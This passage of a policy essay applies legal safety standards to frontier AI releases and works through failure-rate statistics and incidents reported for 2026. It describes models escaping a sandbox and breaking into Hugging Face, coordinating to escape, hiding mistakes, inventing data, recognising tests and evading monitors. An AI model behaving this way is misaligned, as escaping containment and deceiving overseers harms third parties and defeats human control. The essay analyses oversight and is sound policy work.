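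They also found faults in the arguments. One published example used test evidence to directly support the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but didn't explain why the evidence was enough. They warn that safety cases can become "paper safety", documents written to confirm a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly worries about how writing safety cases affects people's thinking, and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence.

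OpenAI's training guidelines address part of this criticism. They require an argument before training continues, and the dissent report is a sensible precaution against paper safety. But Feakins and colleagues criticize proposals to divide safety cases by stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another, and their objection also applies to a case that stops at the end of training.

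The critics are less convincing on how much their methods would achieve. An aircraft engineer can use the properties of the metal to explain why a turbine blade will not break, but an AI developer can document every training decision and still be unable to explain why its model refuses one request and accepts another. Better safety cases would show more clearly that a developer had taken care, but would not by themselves provide the missing failure rates.

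### Risk below a regulator's limit

In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that a regulator set the highest acceptable level for certain catastrophic risks, and that developers show their activities stay below it. Developers could use evidence about a model's behavior, internal workings and training, and about their own security, safety culture and emergency plans.

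This would leave the value judgment to a public body, much as Justice Stevens left the meaning of "significant" to OSHA, and put the burden of proof on the developers. The regulator could choose a number quickly, but developers would then need to measure their risk, and they have no method for measuring catastrophic risk that most experts accept.

A regulator could avoid this problem by limiting something measurable, as the NRC does with damage to reactor cores. For instance, it might require that a team of experts fail to find a jailbreak for biological weapons in 500 hours of trying. Developers could pass such a test, but nobody knows how much risk would remain.

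On November 30, OpenAI made a related proposal that the industry agree on a series of capability thresholds and that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behavior. This could be a demanding test, because OpenAI's own results indicate that monitoring became harder between Sol and Astra.

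The thresholds would depend partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is a measure of capability, not risk. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

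### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 independent tasks and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. The trials therefore put a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the failure rate per task. They make a higher rate hard to believe, but they do not exclude one slightly lower.

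If people use the model for a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 failures daily. The true number could be zero, but the developer cannot tell from these trials. To rule out more than one failure a day at the same level of confidence, it would need about 3 million clean trials. If it had seen a single failure in the first 3,000, the upper bound would rise to about 0.16 percent, or 1,600 failures a day.

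Most failures would be minor, such as deleting the wrong file, so catastrophes should be far rarer. But the developer would also have to show a far lower rate. If a regulator allowed a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year, showing this by watching for disasters would take about 30 million years of operation without one.

OpenAI's tests have the same limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Even if Astra had received none, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about one in 18,000 tasks. The simulation is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but not that Astra is safe.

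Nuclear engineers estimate the rate of rare accidents by combining the failure rates of individual parts, since observing enough accidents could take millions of years. AI developers can try the same with layers of safeguards. Astra's refusals let through 8.5 percent of OpenAI's jailbreak requests. If a separate filter caught 99 percent of those, fewer than one in 1,000 of the original requests would succeed. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, but an attacker will look for requests that defeat both. If the filter caught only half of the requests that got past Astra, more than 4 percent would succeed, 50 times as many.

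Attackers can also keep trying. Even with independent layers, someone who made 1,000 different attempts would have about a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that runs the model itself can notice the attempts and close the account, so its monitoring may matter more than its refusal rate.

### Why real tests prove less

The calculation above assumed 3,000 independent trials that resembled real use, but many tests are variations on a few themes. If a developer wrote 100 versions of each of 30 tasks, and the model always treated the versions alike, the test would amount to only 30 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be almost 10 percent.

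Real tasks can also be longer and stranger than test tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when staff tried a model trained to work for long periods, its persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. Anthropic broadened its tests for Opus 5.5 to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modeled on real incidents, but acknowledged that the testing "still has limits".

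A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. If it detected 90 percent of the trials, only the other 300 would show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The upper bound would then rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million tasks. If it detected every trial, the clean record would provide almost no evidence about its behavior in real use.

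Developers cannot make this correction reliably because they do not know what share of tests a model recognizes as tests. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track this awareness and to set levels at which they would stop, but it would be hard to measure in a model that did not reveal its suspicions in its written reasoning.

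### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped their *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to calling the models "rogue" because OpenAI had directed them at the task and few people understand how limited sandboxes are (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). In a negligence case, her explanation would put more of the responsibility on the people who set up the test.

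Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. In September OpenAI published reports on six less serious cases, involving behavior such as hiding mistakes or inventing data. It cautioned that the reports did not show how often such behavior occurred. It also said it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

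The July break-in is limited evidence about publicly released models, because OpenAI had weakened the tested models' safeguards. Based on later testing, the company believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The incident is much stronger evidence about containment, because the sandbox OpenAI relied on failed. On September 20, another model got limited internet access through a configuration flaw. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology report.

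OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This shows that a developer's internal standard can stop a release, and that a company with large resources and a strong commercial motive could not meet its own standard on schedule.

In response to the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Developers should revise their estimates when new evidence arrives, but a regulator might ask why an assessment that understated the risk in spring could not be wrong again.

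### Reasonable care in three kinds of release

Whether a developer could meet each standard depends on how it releases a model. For example, a model with roughly the abilities of Astra or Opus 5.5 could be released in these three ways. In a *closed release with limited tools*, it runs on the developer's servers and answers questions, but cannot run code or control other software. In an *open-weight release*, anyone can download it. As a *highly autonomous agent*, it runs on the developer's servers and works for hours or days with little supervision, using the internet, other software and its users' passwords.

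A careful developer would probably pass the negligence test for the closed release. It could show a jury months of testing, several layers of safeguards, outside reviews and costly delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and expanded monitoring that adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a company spends $1 billion a year running a model, that monitoring would cost $200 million a year. Under Hand's formula, it is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by more than 1 in 2,500.

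One ignored warning might be enough for the plaintiff, who would not have to show that the whole safety program was poor. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees told executives before the July break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its models during tests. According to the employees, who spoke anonymously, executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time. If this account is right, a jury might well compare OpenAI to Menlove, who ignored warnings about his haystack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, lists other decisions that a plaintiff could examine, such as what staff did when they discovered that models were coordinating to escape.

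OpenAI's later improvements would mostly help it in later cases. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless before it. But once a company and its competitors have adopted a precaution, a jury can ask why it was missing in a later accident.

The agent is a closer case because it can do damage directly and quickly. A developer could say it monitors every action, trains the model to stay within its instructions and can stop a task that goes wrong. The plaintiff would answer that the 2026 incidents made such accidents foreseeable and that OpenAI knew its monitors were becoming easier to evade. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, might be a strong witness. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues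 that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigor than the nuclear and aviation industries, and that OpenAI tends to fix problems only after they appear. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks Anthropic works harder at its safety culture but still underestimates the problem. A developer would probably meet the standard if it gave its agent few privileges and acted promptly on warnings, but might not if it gave the agent broad access soon after a similar accident.

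The developer's case would be weakest for the open-weight release. It could argue that public weights help researchers find flaws, and that an attacker could have used a similar model from someone else. But Anthropic thought Opus 5.5 needed extra biological safeguards, and anyone who downloaded such a model could remove them. The obvious alternative was to keep the model on the developer's own servers, although the public would have lost some of the benefits of openness. If the model had clearly helped cause a mass-casualty attack, a jury would probably find the release careless, but this prediction is uncertain because causation would be hard to prove. A less capable open model, for which the inability argument still works, would probably pass.

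### Reasonable assurance in the same three cases

Reasonable assurance would require a regulator to find that the public had adequate protection, however much care the developer had taken. If the term meant what it does in nuclear regulation, the developer would only have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, and would not have to calculate the probability of disaster.

On this reading, the closed release has a fair chance. Like an early reactor, it has several barriers and a conservative limit on what it can do. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5's jailbreak filters, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. The developer can also withdraw the model if someone finds a serious flaw, whereas nobody can take back escaped radiation.

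An opponent would say the comparison is too favorable to AI, because engineers could calculate how thin the steel at Oyster Creek could safely become, and nobody can do the same for a refusal system. The closed model could also give dangerous biological advice without any tools. There is still perhaps a slightly better than even chance that a regulator could reasonably license the model, if the regulator first wrote detailed rules for testing and monitoring. Without such rules, "reasonable assurance" would mostly mean whatever the official in charge thought was enough.

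The agent would probably fail in its least restricted form. OpenAI wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" in its research, and that frontier training should take place without live internet access. A regulator could reasonably ask why the public should rely on alignment after release. OpenAI would answer that a model has passed many more tests by then, and that monitors watch what it does. Those monitors can miss a model that is trying to evade them, so this answer would be more persuasive, and the agent might pass, if it worked in an isolated copy of a user's files and needed a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

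An open-weight model of this capability would very probably fail. The finding would have to cover the model without its safeguards, and the developer could not make up for weak evidence by restricting who used the model. The best argument for a license is that public weights also help defenders, who can use the model to find and fix security flaws. Under nuclear law, a regulator could not count that benefit toward adequate protection, though an AI statute could require a regulator to count it.

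Apollo, METR and others could give reasonable assurance, in the auditors' sense, that a developer had followed its own safety procedures, but only limited assurance that the model was safe. The redaction terms make even that harder for an outsider to check.

### Substantial evidence

Developers already have substantial evidence for quite broad claims, in the sense that courts use the term when they review agencies. A court would probably uphold an agency's decision to license the closed release based on a system card and an outside evaluator's report, and it would probably also uphold a refusal based on the weaknesses in the same documents. The record on the agent could also support either decision, if the agency explained its reasoning.

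An agency that licensed the open-weight release would need evidence about the model with its safeguards removed, which tests of the safeguarded version would not provide. The license could stand if experts had retrained the model to bring out its dangerous abilities and still found little, but they would probably find more in a model that its own developer placed at CB-1.

Drug law's version of substantial evidence would work well for one kind of claim, that a safeguard reduces harmful answers in a closed release. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the same jailbreak tests and compared the results. With independent testers, a plan fixed in advance and random assignment, such a comparison could resemble the adequate and well-controlled studies that drug law requires. A developer could probably prove the claim this way within months.

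The developer would find it harder to prove that the reduction matters. The attackers in the study might be less skilled than real ones, and refusing 91.5 percent of requests could protect very well against amateurs but poorly against a patient expert. An AI regulator would also have to accept refusal rates as a substitute for measurements of real harm, without the long-term health data that the FDA sometimes has.

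The agent's developer could run controlled studies of particular jobs, such as fixing software in an isolated workspace, and show that monitoring reduces unauthorized actions, but the evidence would cover only those jobs. A claim that the agent behaves acceptably whatever users ask it to do would fail the drug-law test, because no study could represent every possible request. The open-weight developer could not rely on a safeguard study. It would have to show that the model gives little dangerous help without safeguards, and ruling out a small effect could require thousands of participants.

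### Demonstrated safety

If "safe" means free of any risk, no frontier model passes in any of the three forms. But a statute could use "safe" in a more achievable sense, as the drug law does. It requires a company to run all reasonably applicable tests and show that a product's benefits outweigh its risks in its labeled use. A developer seeking approval for a closed model with limited tools could submit test results and point to large benefits for its users, and a sympathetic agency might approve the model.

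An unsympathetic agency could refuse just as easily. Under that law, results that "do not show" safety count against the applicant, and much of the developers' evidence is of this kind. They have shown that models improved, that testers failed to find a critical jailbreak or that the remaining risk is "low". Third parties would bear much of that risk, so the benefits to users might not offset it the way a dangerous drug's benefits can offset its risks to the patient. The closed release would therefore probably fail unless the legislature or the agency defined "safe" through specific tests, as the FDA does for food additives with its hundredfold margin. With such tests, it could pass even though nobody had measured the chance of a catastrophe.

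The agent would fail under most plausible definitions. A developer could cite Astra's clean record in the tests where Sol often tried to break out. But if OpenAI had run 100 of those tests, a clean record would still be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 3 percent, and an agent with real passwords may have similar opportunities to break out many times a day. OpenAI would also have difficulty explaining to a regulator its statement that the industry has not sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring. At most, the agent could plausibly get approval for certain tasks, with strict limits on access.

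The open-weight release would fail too. More testing would not help much, because it would most likely show more clearly that the bare model is dangerous. The developer could wait until better defenses, such as wider screening of DNA orders, made the same abilities less harmful, or it could release a smaller model. If thorough tests showed that even experts could not retrain the smaller model to give serious help with a weapon, that model might meet a demanding version of the standard, although later techniques could bring out abilities the testers had missed.
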